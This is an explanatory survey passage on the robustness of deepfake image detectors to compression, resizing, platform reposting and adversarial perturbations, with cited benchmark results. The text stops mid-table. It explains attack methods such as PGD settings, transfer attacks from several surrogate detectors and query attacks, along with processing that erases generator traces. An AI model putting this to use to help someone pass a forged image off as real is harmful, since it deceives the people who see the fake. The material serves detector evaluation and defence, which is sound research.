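# Robustness of deepfake detectors to natural corruptions and to adversarial perturbations

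## What separates an ordinary degradation from an attack?

A deepfake detector is a classifier that scores how likely an image, video or recording is to be fake. Many detectors look for faint statistical traces that generators or editing tools leave behind, and these traces are easily lost when a file is processed. An app that compresses a picture can erase them unintentionally, and a person who wants a fake to pass as real can erase them on purpose. Robustness research measures how much a detector's answers change when a file is altered in ways that don't affect whether it is fake.

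In the narrow sense, used by Lu and Ebrahimi (2023) in *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations*, a "deepfake" is a face manipulation, where software changes the expression, attributes or identity of a face. The wide sense also includes pictures that a model such as Stable Diffusion generates entirely from a text prompt. Robustness studies cover both, and some cover video and cloned voices. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Image Detection*, also distinguish passive detectors, which detect accidental traces, from watermark detectors, which detect a hidden signal embedded by the generator's maker. The deepfake robustness literature studies passive detectors.

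A detector gives each item x a score s(x) and compares it with an operating threshold t. Its verdict f(x) is "fake" when s(x) exceeds t and "real" otherwise. The choice of threshold varies. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, used 0.5 as their standard but switched to 0.9 for a closer look at HIVE, a commercial service whose makers suggest that value.

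### One image, two histories

Suppose someone posts a fake portrait, 1,024 pixels square and generated by StyleGAN, on Telegram. In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) sent 60,000 images through three social networks and compared the uploaded and downloaded versions. Telegram shrank images taller than 800 pixels to that height and recompressed them at JPEG quality 85, on a scale where lower numbers mean more lost detail. The portrait would therefore come back at 800 by 800 pixels. Facebook would have shrunk it to 720 pixels wide and recompressed it at a quality between 61 and 92, depending on the picture. X would have kept its size and recompressed it at 87.

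Popular images are shared repeatedly. To imitate this, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, passed 20,000 images through two to six rounds of sharing on eight platforms. Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, instead collected 9,646 copies of 162 images that had gone viral. They point out that the same detector can give very different scores to two copies of one image. In copies they made in the laboratory, the scores of real and fake images overlapped more with each round of processing. Platforms compress images to save storage and bandwidth, and nobody who shares or processes the images along the way consults a detector.

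In the second case, someone alters the portrait before posting it so that a detector will score it as real. Researchers usually simulate this with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the detector's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, and then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. It returns any pixel past a fixed limit to that limit, then repeats the procedure. Mavali and colleagues ran ten rounds with steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, so no pixel could end up more than eight brightness levels (out of 255) from where it started.

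Both portraits may look untouched, and the size of the change does not show whether an image was attacked or only processed by a social network. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, is a common measure of how close a changed image stays to its original, and higher values mean closer. Dell'Anna and colleagues measured averages of 36.2 for Facebook, 37.1 for Telegram and 39.3 for X. The five attacks that Mavali and colleagues tried averaged between 31.6 and 49.5. The two teams used different images, so the comparison is rough, but the ranges overlap, and the mildest attack changed its images much less than any of the three networks did.

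### Intent and optimisation

Motive also fails to separate an attack from ordinary degradation, though some definitions rely on it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt the view that an adversarial example is an input "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". That definition suits a discussion of security but works less well for measurement, because people can degrade a fake on purpose without knowing anything about the detector. Guo and colleagues note that ordinary users and attackers both apply JPEG compression. Mavali and colleagues allow for an attacker who blurs an image or adds noise before uploading it, in the hope of hiding forensic traces. Lu and Ebrahimi observe that flipping a video upside down can be enough to fool a detector. If a forger and an ordinary user each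 compress the same fake to quality 50, one out of malice and the other to save space, the resulting files are identical and the detector gives them the same score.

A useful test for separating an ordinary degradation from an attack is whether the choice of change depended on how a detector responds. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a procedure that ignores the defender's model, whatever its author wanted, defines a distribution over inputs that the defender can sample and train on. A procedure that uses the model's parameters has no fixed distribution, because its output changes whenever the model does. By this test, compression that a forger applies deliberately but without consulting a detector belongs with the natural corruptions. If the forger tries twenty quality settings and keeps the one with the lowest detector score, the result is an optimised degradation, an ordinary operation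 whose strength or placement someone has tuned against a detector.

One common kind of attack is harder to classify. An attacker who cannot access the detector may compute the change on other detectors and hope that it also fools the target. Strictly speaking, that change does not depend on the model under test, and a defender with enough examples could train on them. It still counts as adversarial because a search for detector errors produced it, and it works to the extent that the detectors share weaknesses.

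### Two ways of counting errors

The distinction becomes exact once it is written as two formulas. Let x be an item and y its true label, and let 1[·] equal 1 when the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. For natural corruptions, let T be a random change from a fixed distribution:

**Corruption error** = E over (x, y) and T of 1[f(T(x)) ≠ y]

Here E means the average. Draw an item, draw a change, apply it, and count one error if the verdict is wrong. For attacks, let Δ be the set of allowed changes δ:

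**Adversarial error** = E over (x, y) of max over δ in Δ of 1[f(x + δ) ≠ y]

Here each item is tested against the whole set and counts as an error if any δ in the set produces a wrong verdict. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) write both quantities in one notation for any loss function; the versions here are for right-or-wrong errors.

The corruption formula requires a distribution, which researchers have to choose. Guillaro and colleagues based theirs on the viral copies they had collected. At each step of their simulated reposting, an image has a 50% chance of being cropped, a 60% chance of being resized and a 95% chance of being compressed, with JPEG qualities that follow those they observed online. Most benchmarks use a cruder distribution, a short list of equally weighted corruptions. The result is an average over that list, which may not reflect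 the traffic on a given platform.

Suppose a detector faces four fakes and four allowed changes, and each change fools it on exactly one fake, a different one each time. Four of the sixteen combinations end in error, so the average error is 25%. But an attacker who can choose the change for each fake always succeeds, so the worst-case error is 100%. Because a maximum is never below the average, the adversarial error is at least as high as the corruption error whenever the random corruptions are drawn from the same set of changes that the attacker searches.

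It also matters whether the maximum is taken inside or outside the average over images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) made the contrast between average-case corruption and worst-case attack standard in image recognition, but its formula for the adversarial side takes the worst case outside the average. Read literally, the formula applies a single worst-case perturbation to every image. In the example above, that gives 25%, since no single change fools the detector more than once. Attacks of this kind exist and are called universal perturbations, but PGD searches for a new perturbation for each image.

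Some deepfake papers use "worst-case" more loosely. *Detecting Deepfakes via Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2026) reports a worst-case drop of 0.106 for its own detector, whose AUROC (a ranking score, defined below) fell from 0.963 on clean data to 0.857 under Gaussian noise. Noise was the most damaging of four fixed conditions; the others were blur and two levels of JPEG compression. This is still a corruption score, because every image received the same treatment, with no search for a perturbation that would fool the detector.

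Robustness can also be measured between the average and the worst case. Robey and colleagues propose counting an image as failed only if more than a share ρ of the allowed changes fool the classifier. With ρ at 1%, the classifier can fail on up to 1% of the changes to an image and still pass. The worst case also need not be limited to added pixel patterns. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) defines it over a set of functions applied to the image, which could be blurs of different widths.

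In published tests the two sets are seldom the same, so the inequality is of little use for interpreting published scores. The noise in the Hamiltonian paper has a variance of 0.01. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of about 25 steps out of 255, and roughly three-quarters of pixel values change by more than eight steps. Practically no image with that much noise would fit within a limit of 8/255. The set within that limit also contains an enormous number of faint, precisely arranged patterns that random noise would almost never produce. A detector could do well on either set and badly on the other, so neither score puts a bound on the other.

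Adversarial error is also harder to measure. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) points out that computing it exactly would require solving an NP-hard problem (one with no known efficient method) for every item in the test set. Researchers run attacks instead. Because an attack can fail even when a damaging change exists, the error they measure is a lower limit on the true error. Measurements of corruption error have only ordinary sampling uncertainty.

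### Severity, budget and access

Severity is the strength of a corruption, and each operation has its own parameter for it. Lu and Ebrahimi vary JPEG quality from 95 down to 30 and Gaussian noise from a level of 5 up to 50. Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed five levels for each of 15 corruptions, giving 75 conditions, and deepfake research has adopted the five-level convention. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (2026), for instance, applies noise, blur, compression, brightness and contrast changes at five levels each and reports one average per corruption. Such an average can hide the fact that a detector works at four levels but fails at the fifth.

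For attacks, the corresponding setting is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel. Mavali and colleagues tried 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The budget makes attacks comparable in tests, but real forgers don't have to keep to it. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate streaming a boxing match, who has to preserve the content but can crop the picture oddly, because viewers will put up with that as long as they can see the fight.

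A test must also specify what the attacker knows about the detector. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For detectors, that knowledge has three levels.

| Attack | What the attacker has | How the search works |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The detector's full design and parameters | Follows the detector's own gradients |
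| Transfer | Other detectors, known as surrogates | Follows the surrogates' gradients, then tries the result on the target |
| Query | Only the answers the detector returns | Submits altered images and adjusts to the replies |

Many papers call both transfer and query attacks "black-box", although a transfer attacker may never query the detector before the final attempt. Query attacks also differ in how much of the detector's output the attacker sees. Guo and colleagues tested a score-based attack and a decision-based one. The score-based attack adds random noise to square patches and keeps changes that lower the probability of the correct answer. The decision-based attack uses only the "fake" or "real" verdict, so it starts from an image altered so heavily that the detector already misclassifies it, then works back towards the original.

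### Reading the scores

Papers rarely print the two error formulas. They report a few metrics instead, and these can give conflicting results for the same attack. As an example, suppose there are four fakes and four real images, with invented scores, and only the fakes are attacked.

| | Scores of the fakes | Scores of the real images |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
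| After the attack | 0.55, 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real item. In this example, the fake scores higher in fourteen of the sixteen pairs before the attack, an AUROC of 87.5%, and in nine afterwards, or 56%. A degradation that only erases the evidence pushes AUROC towards 50%, the result of guessing, whereas a value near 0% means that the detector rates nearly every fake as more genuine than nearly every real image. Mavali and colleagues also divide the drop in AUROC by the AUROC before the attack, which gives a drop ratio of 36% here.

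Unlike AUROC, a detector in use needs a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this detector catches three of the four fakes before the attack (a true positive rate of 75%) and wrongly flags one of the four real images (a false positive rate of 25%). Guo and colleagues name attacks after the mistake they cause. A removal attack gets a fake accepted as real, and a forgery attack gets a real image flagged as fake. Because the two mistakes have different consequences, many evaluations fix the false positive rate and then measure how many fakes the detector still catches. Mavali and colleagues fix it at 5%. With only four real images, the nearest equivalent is to allow no false positives, which means a threshold of 0.70. The detector then catches half the fakes before the attack and none after it.

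Attack success rate is the share of items classified correctly before the attack that are misclassified after it. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches three fakes before the attack and misses two of them after it, so the rate is 67%. At a threshold of 0.35, the same scores give a rate of 50%, because the detector catches four fakes before the attack and misses two of them after it. Mavali and colleagues leave this metric out because, they argue, it cannot distinguish a powerful attack from a detector that was already weak. Counting only the items that were classified correctly beforehand partly addresses this objection, but the rate doesn't show how many there were, so a detector that catches one fake in a hundred and misses it after the attack has a rate of 100%.

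AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it can also hide a failure. Halving every score in the first row of the table would leave the ranking and the AUROC of 87.5% unchanged, but the detector would then miss every fake at a threshold of 0.5. Ordinary handling can cause similar shifts. In Guillaro and colleagues' data, both the average score and its spread changed with image quality.

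## How much do ordinary degradations cost an image detector?

How much accuracy a detector loses depends on which evidence it uses and how much of that evidence survives the processing. Many detectors use patterns only a few pixels wide. An image generator typically builds a small grid of values and enlarges it in steps to full size, and each enlargement makes neighbouring pixels depend on one another in a regular way. A detector called NPR (for "neighbouring pixel relationships") measures this dependence directly. Others look for this regularity in the image's frequency spectrum, which shows how much of the image consists of coarse patterns and how much of fine ones. These traces are much fainter than the picture itself and viewers do not notice when they are gone, so the usual ways of shrinking a file tend to remove them early.

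### How compression, blur and resizing remove the traces

JPEG compression cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a step size fixed for that pattern. The steps are generally larger for the finer patterns, which the eye barely notices, and grow as the quality setting falls.

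Suppose a generator leaves a faint checkerboard on a plain patch of an image, with pixels alternately two brightness levels above and below the average. The strongest wave pattern in that checkerboard has a strength of about 13. With the JPEG standard's example table, scaled as most software scales it, compression at quality 90 rounds this strength to the nearest multiple of 20, which is 20, so the checkerboard remains in a distorted form. At quality 75 the step is 50, so this pattern and the weaker ones all round to zero, and the decompressed patch is completely plain.

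Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A blur with a width (σ) of one pixel removes more than 98% of the contrast from stripes that alternate every column, but less than 1% from a pattern that repeats every 50 pixels. Shrinking an image also averages neighbours, and a half-size copy has too few pixels to hold a pattern that alternated at every pixel of the original. Enlarging an image computes new pixels from their neighbours, much as a generator does when it enlarges its own grid, so a genuine photograph may pick up the kind of regularity that some detectors associate with fakes.

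Processing an image can make a detector miss fakes, by erasing evidence, or flag real images, by adding misleading patterns. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in conventional detectors. JPEG and repeated compression mostly increased missed fakes. Neural compression, in which a neural network rebuilds the picture from a compact code, mostly increased false alarms.

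Some of the apparent effect of compression has another cause. In *TextRich*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on posters, receipts, tables and other text-heavy images made by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. NPR caught 81% of the fakes, and none of the other four caught more than 17%. Compression at quality 65 cut NPR's detection rate to nearly zero in all six categories, but a Gaussian blur with σ = 3 hardly affected it. The loss of the fine pixel patterns that NPR reads would explain the drop under compression, but the blur should remove those patterns even more thoroughly.

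File formats may explain the discrepancy. The fakes in *TextRich* are lossless PNG files, while some of the real images are JPEGs. A detector that treats signs of compression as evidence of a real photograph would do well on such a collection, keep its score under blur and fail once someone compressed the fakes. To block this shortcut on benchmarks with the same imbalance, Wang, Li and colleagues compressed all the fakes at quality 96, a very mild setting, before testing (*Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, 2026). On one of these benchmarks, GenImage, NPR then had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real images and on fakes) of 46.74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

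### What large pretrained models keep

Many recent detectors start from a large vision model trained for another purpose. UnivFD, an early example, trains only a simple classifier on features from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Such features mainly describe coarse properties such as objects and layout, which remain recognisable after moderate compression or blur.

The *REALIS* results show that using CLIP does not always make a detector robust to image processing. When detectors were trained on the same data, UnivFD, which uses CLIP, had an AUROC of 82.3% on the hardest images and 75.2% after those images were processed. The AUROC of SPAI, which analyses the frequency spectrum, fell from 82.7% to 59.4%. But RINE, which also uses CLIP, fell from 85.1% to 63.4%. RINE takes its features from CLIP's intermediate layers, which may carry more of the fine detail that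 processing destroys.

Local edits can be even harder to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues also tested detectors on AutoSplice, a set of photographs in which a generator has replaced one region. C2P-CLIP, another detector built on CLIP, scored 75.56% at JPEG quality 100 and 54.69% at quality 90. Building a detector on a pretrained model evidently does not guarantee robustness, even to light compression.

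A detector may also withstand corruption because it relies on features that have little to do with whether an image is fake. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* that detectors built on pretrained features rely too much on what a picture shows and overlook small local defects. They trained a whole-image classifier on real cats and generated dogs, then tested it on real dogs and generated cats, and its performance dropped sharply. A detector that had learned to call dogs fake would give the same answers under any blur that left the dog recognisable. Stability under corruption is therefore useful only if the detector also works on unfamiliar subjects and generators.

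### One operation at increasing severity

The simplest robustness test applies a single operation at several severities and changes nothing else. It shows which operation causes a failure and at what severity the failure begins.

*Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) includes such sweeps for five detectors. Its own detector, CuRe, trains on blends of real and generated images and learns to estimate how much of each blend is generated. Among the others, DRCT and DDA train on real images and a generator's reconstructions of them, and GAPL trains on the output of thousands of generators. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over 20 sets of images.

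| JPEG quality | UnivFD | DRCT | DDA | GAPL | CuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.70% | 73.40% | 85.00% | 91.30% | 92.80% |
| 90 | 72.19% | 72.00% | 82.00% | 89.14% | 93.09% |
| 70 | 73.22% | 71.09% | 77.23% | 85.78% | 92.74% |
| 50 | 70.64% | 67.73% | 74.17% | 81.87% | 91.72% |
| 30 | 64.78% | 64.71% | 70.53% | 74.68% | 90.43% |

GAPL loses the most, 16.6 percentage points, while UnivFD loses 9.9. But a detector that starts closer to 50%, the score expected from guessing, has less to lose. The four older detectors each lose between 37% and 41% of their advantage over guessing, while CuRe loses less than 6%. Differences in training data may account for some of this gap, because the experimenters retrained UnivFD on CuRe's training data but used the released versions of DRCT, DDA and GAPL.

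The losses are smaller at the qualities that social networks use. Facebook, Telegram and X recompressed images at qualities between 61 and 92 in the measurements described earlier. At qualities 90 and 70, the four older detectors lost between one and eight points.

The ranking also changes with the operation. Halving the image size lowered DDA's score by almost ten points but slightly raised GAPL's. Enlarging the image by half slightly raised DDA's score and reduced GAPL's by almost six points. Under a blur of σ = 2, DDA fell to 70.01%, while UnivFD, the weaker detector on clean images, scored 74.48%.

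Averages can hide such reversals. Wang, Li and colleagues ran similar sweeps on twelve detectors. Their own detector, PRL, averaged 92.1% over fourteen degraded settings, compared with 91.7% for GAPL and 90.6% for DDA. PRL was the best at every enlargement, but it did worse than both GAPL and DDA when images were shrunk to half size or JPEG quality dropped below 80. A platform that shrinks images and compresses them heavily would have reason to prefer GAPL or DDA, despite their lower averages.

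### Random chains and the NTIRE challenge

A file in circulation usually goes through several operations, and a detector that withstands each one alone may fail when they are combined. A second kind of test therefore applies random chains of operations. These tests cover far more conditions than a sweep, but they make it harder to tell which operation caused the detector to fail.

One such test was a competition at NTIRE, an image restoration workshop held with the computer vision conference CVPR. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) report in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* that the organisers assembled 108,750 real images and 185,750 fakes from 42 generators. Each fake was generated from a prompt describing a real image, so the two classes had similar subjects. The organisers also matched resolutions, aspect ratios and JPEG qualities, which removed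 some of the shortcuts described above.

The challenge used 36 kinds of transformation. In the validation and test sets, half the images of each class went through a chain of one to five transformations, drawn from different groups such as noise, blur and compression, each at a random strength. The organisers computed AUROC separately for the clean and the distorted images and ranked the teams by the distorted score. There were 511 registered participants, and 20 teams submitted valid final solutions. The table shows the top nine teams, with scores averaged over an open and a hidden test set.

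| Team | Clean AUROC | Distorted AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MICV | 0.9974 | 0.9723 |
| Ant International | 0.9972 | 0.9721 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.9786 | 0.9251 |
| INTSIG | 0.9853 | 0.9130 |
| vincentlc | 0.9527 | 0.8730 |
| UESTC | 0.9729 | 0.8679 |
| Reagvis Labs | 0.9452 | 0.8603 |
| PSU | 0.9227 | 0.8408 |
| Shallow Real | 0.9953 | 0.8336 |

(INTSIG's clean score here is the mean of its two test scores. The official average, 0.9897, is higher than either of them and must be an error.)

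MICV and Shallow Real perform almost equally well on clean images. Given a real image and a fake, MICV's detector rates the real one as more likely to be fake in 0.26% of pairs, and Shallow Real's does so in 0.47%. On distorted images, these error rates rise to 2.8% for MICV and 16.6% for Shallow Real, about 11 and 35 times as high.

So a near-perfect clean score did not guarantee a good score on corrupted images, although the two were correlated. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.62, and without Shallow Real it would be 0.95. *REALIS*, a later dataset from several of the same organisers, gives a correlation of 0.81 across all the detectors tested on it. Clean scores are informative about detectors as a group but can be badly wrong about a single detector, which is a problem for anyone who has to choose one.

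The challenge results do not establish why Shallow Real fell. Shallow Real used a single model built on DINOv3, a large vision model trained without labels. MICV combined six DINOv3 models and trained on millions of images, with distortions ranging from single operations to long sequences. Ant International used two models of seven billion parameters each and applied up to six distortions to each training image. Both leaders used larger systems than Shallow Real and graded their training distortions from mild to heavy, and either choice could have helped.

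The distorted score also covers more than ordinary handling. The transformations include watermark-removal attacks, which perturb an image to destroy a hidden signal. One version changes how CLIP or another network represents the image. Several teams built on CLIP, so this version might act as a transfer attack on their detectors, but the challenge gives no separate score for it. When choosing operations, the organisers also used their own trained detectors to identify the most damaging distortions, but nobody tuned a chain of distortions to a particular image or to a contestant's model. A distorted AUROC of 0.97 is therefore mainly a corruption score with a small adversarial component.

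*REALIS* makes chains easier to interpret. It draws on 35 transformations at five strengths, records the chain applied to each image, and compares every processed image with its clean version. Mixed recompression (different formats in succession), glass blur and shot noise were among the most damaging, and repeated recompression hurt detection even at its lowest strength. Because a chain can contain several operations, these results do not isolate the effect of each one. The best detector trained on *REALIS* reached an AUROC of only 0.752 on the hardest processed images. The NTIRE winners scored far higher on their own test, but the two tests use different selections of images, and neither winner appears in the *REALIS* results.

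### Images that have passed through real platforms

Simulated chains contain only the operations their designers thought of. Researchers can instead send images through actual services and download the results. This captures processing that platforms do not document, but researchers cannot control what happens to each file.

RRDataset, from Li and colleagues, is the most thorough example. Besides the repeated sharing on eight platforms described earlier, it includes a harsher treatment called re-digitisation, for which the researchers scanned colour prints of the images and photographed the images in print, on screens and as projections. They fine-tuned almost all of their 17 detectors on part of the dataset and tested ten general-purpose vision-language models without any training. The table shows the share of fakes that six of these systems caught.

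| System | Original | After sharing | After re-digitisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.52% | 92.82% | 64.34% |
| DIRE | 89.72% | 90.34% | 1.42% |
| AIDE | 78.95% | 74.72% | 76.04% |
| UnivFD | 64.79% | 44.61% | 36.15% |
| SAFE | 98.29% | 0.88% | 2.29% |
| GPT-4o | 96.30% | 79.41% | 69.23% |

Of the 17 detectors, SAFE caught the most fakes before sharing but missed almost all of them afterward. Its accuracy on real images rose from 88.22% to 98.85% because it called nearly every image real. Sharing may have destroyed the evidence that an image was fake, or it may only have pushed the scores below the operating threshold, in which case a lower threshold would recover part of the performance. The published accuracies are not enough to tell which happened.

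UnivFD lost 20 points when images were shared, even though it uses CLIP features, making it another exception to the rule that pretrained models lose less. AIDE, which combines CLIP features with low-level cues, was much more stable. Li and colleagues attribute this stability to the semantic information from CLIP, but their test does not separate the effect of the CLIP features from that of the low-level cues.

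People also find processed images harder to judge. In the same study, participants who judged everyday scenes caught 65% of the original fakes, 47% of the shared ones and 42% of the re-digitised ones. After a short learning phase with a few further examples, they caught 66% of the shared fakes.

Newer detectors still make many errors on these images. *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) reports that its detector identifies 76.74% of RRDataset's original fakes but 45.36% after re-digitisation, while its accuracy on real images stays between 85% and 92%. *Learning Continuous Source Responses* reports a balanced accuracy of 81.5% for CuRe on the original, shared and re-digitised images combined, compared with 75.1% for GAPL and 71.6% for DDA. On RealChain, a dataset that pairs clean images with copies degraded by chains of operations, CuRe scores 79.7% and no other detector exceeds 68%.

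Scores are higher on WildRF, a collection of images found on Reddit, Facebook and X. CuRe reaches 95.8% there, with little difference between the three sites. But WildRF doesn't include the unprocessed originals, so its scores measure how well a detector works on images from those sites, not how much accuracy it loses because of the sites' processing. Measuring that loss requires the original and processed versions of each image, as in RRDataset or the TrueFake collection of uploads and downloads described earlier.

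### Corruptions that the detector has already seen

Most detector builders train on randomly corrupted copies of the data, a practice called augmentation. A detector trained on JPEG-compressed copies learns to rely on traces that survive JPEG compression. If the test then applies JPEG compression from the same range of qualities, the score measures how well the detector learned to handle that operation, and is much weaker evidence of how it would handle one that destroys different traces.

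Testing a detector on one kind of degradation can miss its weakness to another, as DIRE's results in the RRDataset table show. DIRE rebuilds an image with a diffusion model, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion, and measures how far the copy differs from the original. Its catch rate was unchanged after up to six rounds of sharing, but fell almost to zero after images were printed or shown on a screen or projector and redigitized just once.

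Fine-tuning on a dataset can also greatly improve a detector's accuracy on it. After fine-tuning on RRDataset, DRCT classified 89.59% of that dataset's images correctly. *Learning Continuous Source Responses* tested the released version of DRCT without this fine-tuning and measured 60.5%. The 29-point gap overstates the effect of familiarity with the corruptions, because fine-tuning also taught the detector about the dataset's subjects and generators, and the two studies may not have used the same variant of DRCT.

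The NTIRE organisers tried to limit this advantage by changing the distortions between stages. They supplied code for 12 transformations with the training data and used 24 in the hidden test, so at least half of the test transformations were not in the supplied set. Shallow Real and vincentlc both trained with the supplied distortions, and vincentlc applied up to three of them to every training image. They scored 0.8336 and 0.8730 on distorted images, so much of the damage from the wider set evidently remained despite this training. TeleAI-TeleGuard inspected the validation images and added speckle noise, colour casts and moiré patterns, which seemed to match them better. It finished third with 0.9251, although its higher score may partly reflect how well it guessed the contents of the test.

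*REALIS* separates training and test corruptions more strictly. It trained detectors with classical corruptions such as JPEG, blur, noise, cropping and colour changes, and reserved neural compression, recompression chains, watermarks and adversarial attacks for testing. On its standard test set, DIRE's AUROC fell from 97.3% on clean images to 77.9% on processed ones, RINE's fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, and UnivFD's fell only from 92.8% to 86.3%. Because the processed images mix familiar and unfamiliar operations, these figures do not show how much of each loss came from the unfamiliar ones. The most direct hint that unfamiliar operations contributed is that repeated recompression was harmful even at its mildest setting, although the detectors had trained on single JPEG compression.

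Neither NTIRE nor *REALIS* reports separate scores for corruptions seen and unseen in training. Comparing the two would be the most direct way to measure how much augmentation inflates a detector's apparent robustness. The available results are much stronger evidence that this inflation occurs than of how large it is.

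## How is resistance to attack measured, and what do the tests find?

In an attack test, the tester searches for a change to each image that makes the detector fail, rather than applying a list of changes chosen in advance, as in a corruption test. The result depends partly on how well the tester searches, so two teams can test the same detector with the same perturbation budget and report very different levels of robustness.

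### The attack as an optimisation problem

Adversarial error, as defined earlier, counts an image as failed if any allowed change produces a wrong verdict. A search cannot easily use verdicts alone, because a tiny change to a pixel almost always leaves the verdict as it was and gives no hint of which direction to try next. Attacks therefore usually work with the detector's loss, which changes smoothly. For a fake image, a common choice is −log p, where p is the probability the detector assigns to "fake". This loss is 0.05 when the detector is 95% sure of the right answer, 0.69 when it is 50% sure and 3.0 when it is 5% sure. The attack is then an optimisation problem:

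**Maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i**

Here L is the loss and ε the perturbation budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, showed that many earlier attacks were attempts to solve this one problem. Their own tool was PGD, the method described earlier, which repeats a single update:

**δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L))**

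The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which each pixel must change to raise the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step α, and the clip function keeps each pixel's total change within the budget. With a budget of eight brightness levels and a step of three, a pixel whose gradient stays positive has moved three levels after one round, six after two and eight after three, since nine would exceed the budget. PGD recomputes the gradient every round because the best direction changes as the image does.

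This procedure can stop at a local peak and miss a higher one elsewhere. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The final losses were tightly clustered, which suggests that other gradient methods would not find much higher peaks, although such peaks could still exist. The images were handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, so the finding may not apply to deepfake detectors.

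### What white-box, transfer and query tests stand for

A white-box test represents an attacker who has downloaded the detector, as anyone can when researchers publish its code and parameters. It is also a sensible test for a private detector. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies a principle from cryptography, that a defender should not rely on keeping the design secret. An attacker with full access can do everything a less informed attacker can, so a detector that withstands every possible white-box attack within a budget also withstands transfer and query attacks within it. A detector that withstands transfer and query attacks may still fail against a white-box attack.

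A transfer test simulates an attack on a platform that screens uploads with a private detector and never reveals the scores. The forger has to develop the attack on public detectors and may get only one attempt at the platform's own.

A query test simulates an attack on a service that checks any file a visitor submits. The number of queries allowed matters as much as the size of the change to the file, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) treats it as a second limit on the attacker. The form of the service's answer matters as well. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest attacks that use the model's scores can succeed within dozens of queries, while attacks that use only its verdict need thousands. A service can make either kind of attack harder by banning accounts that appear to be testing variants of an image.

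Concern about deepfake detectors specifically goes back to *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020). The paper tested a detector with an AUROC of about 0.95, which had stayed above 0.94 under JPEG compression and blur. A white-box attack reduced the AUROC to 0.0005, meaning that the detector almost always rated real images as more likely to be fake than fake ones. A transfer attack reduced it to 0.22, which was arguably more worrying because it meant that keeping a detector private would not protect it.

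### RAID: images made to fool seven detectors

Running attacks takes expertise and computing time, and many papers on new detectors leave them out. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of already perturbed images, so anyone can test a detector without running the attacks. The revised version contains 216,000 images, made by perturbing 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 fakes from four text-to-image generators with three attack methods, each at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255.

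To make perturbations that transfer, the attack searches for changes that raise the average loss across seven detectors. These include UnivFD, RINE and two versions of DRCT, which also appear in the corruption tests. Before building the dataset, Eddoubi and colleagues ran a white-box PGD attack on each of the seven. At 16/255, AUROC fell to 0.00 for five detectors and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two.

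They also tested each detector's perturbed images on the other six. For one detector, a convolutional network (a type of network that scans an image with small filters) from Corvi and colleagues, the results depended heavily on which detector the images were made to fool. All four attacks used PGD with the same budget of 16/255.

| Detectors used to compute the attack | AUROC of the Corvi detector |
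|---|---|
| UnivFD, built on CLIP | 0.93 |
| The six other detectors together | 0.13 |
| A closely related convolutional network | 0.06 |
| The Corvi detector itself | 0.00 |

A test that used only UnivFD to craft the attack would have made this detector look robust. Perturbations from one CLIP-based detector generally transferred well to the others but hardly affected the Corvi detector or its close relative. Each source, used alone, left at least one target almost unaffected. When the attack used six detectors jointly against the seventh, the seventh's AUROC always fell to 0.36 or lower. As the table shows, the joint attack was not always stronger than the best single source, but it worked without knowledge of the target's design.

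The released images use all seven detectors as sources, so a fair test requires other detectors. Eddoubi and colleagues tested nine others on the images made with PGD. They trained four by adding simple classifiers to existing vision models and used the other five as their developers released them.

| Unseen detector | Clean AUROC | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
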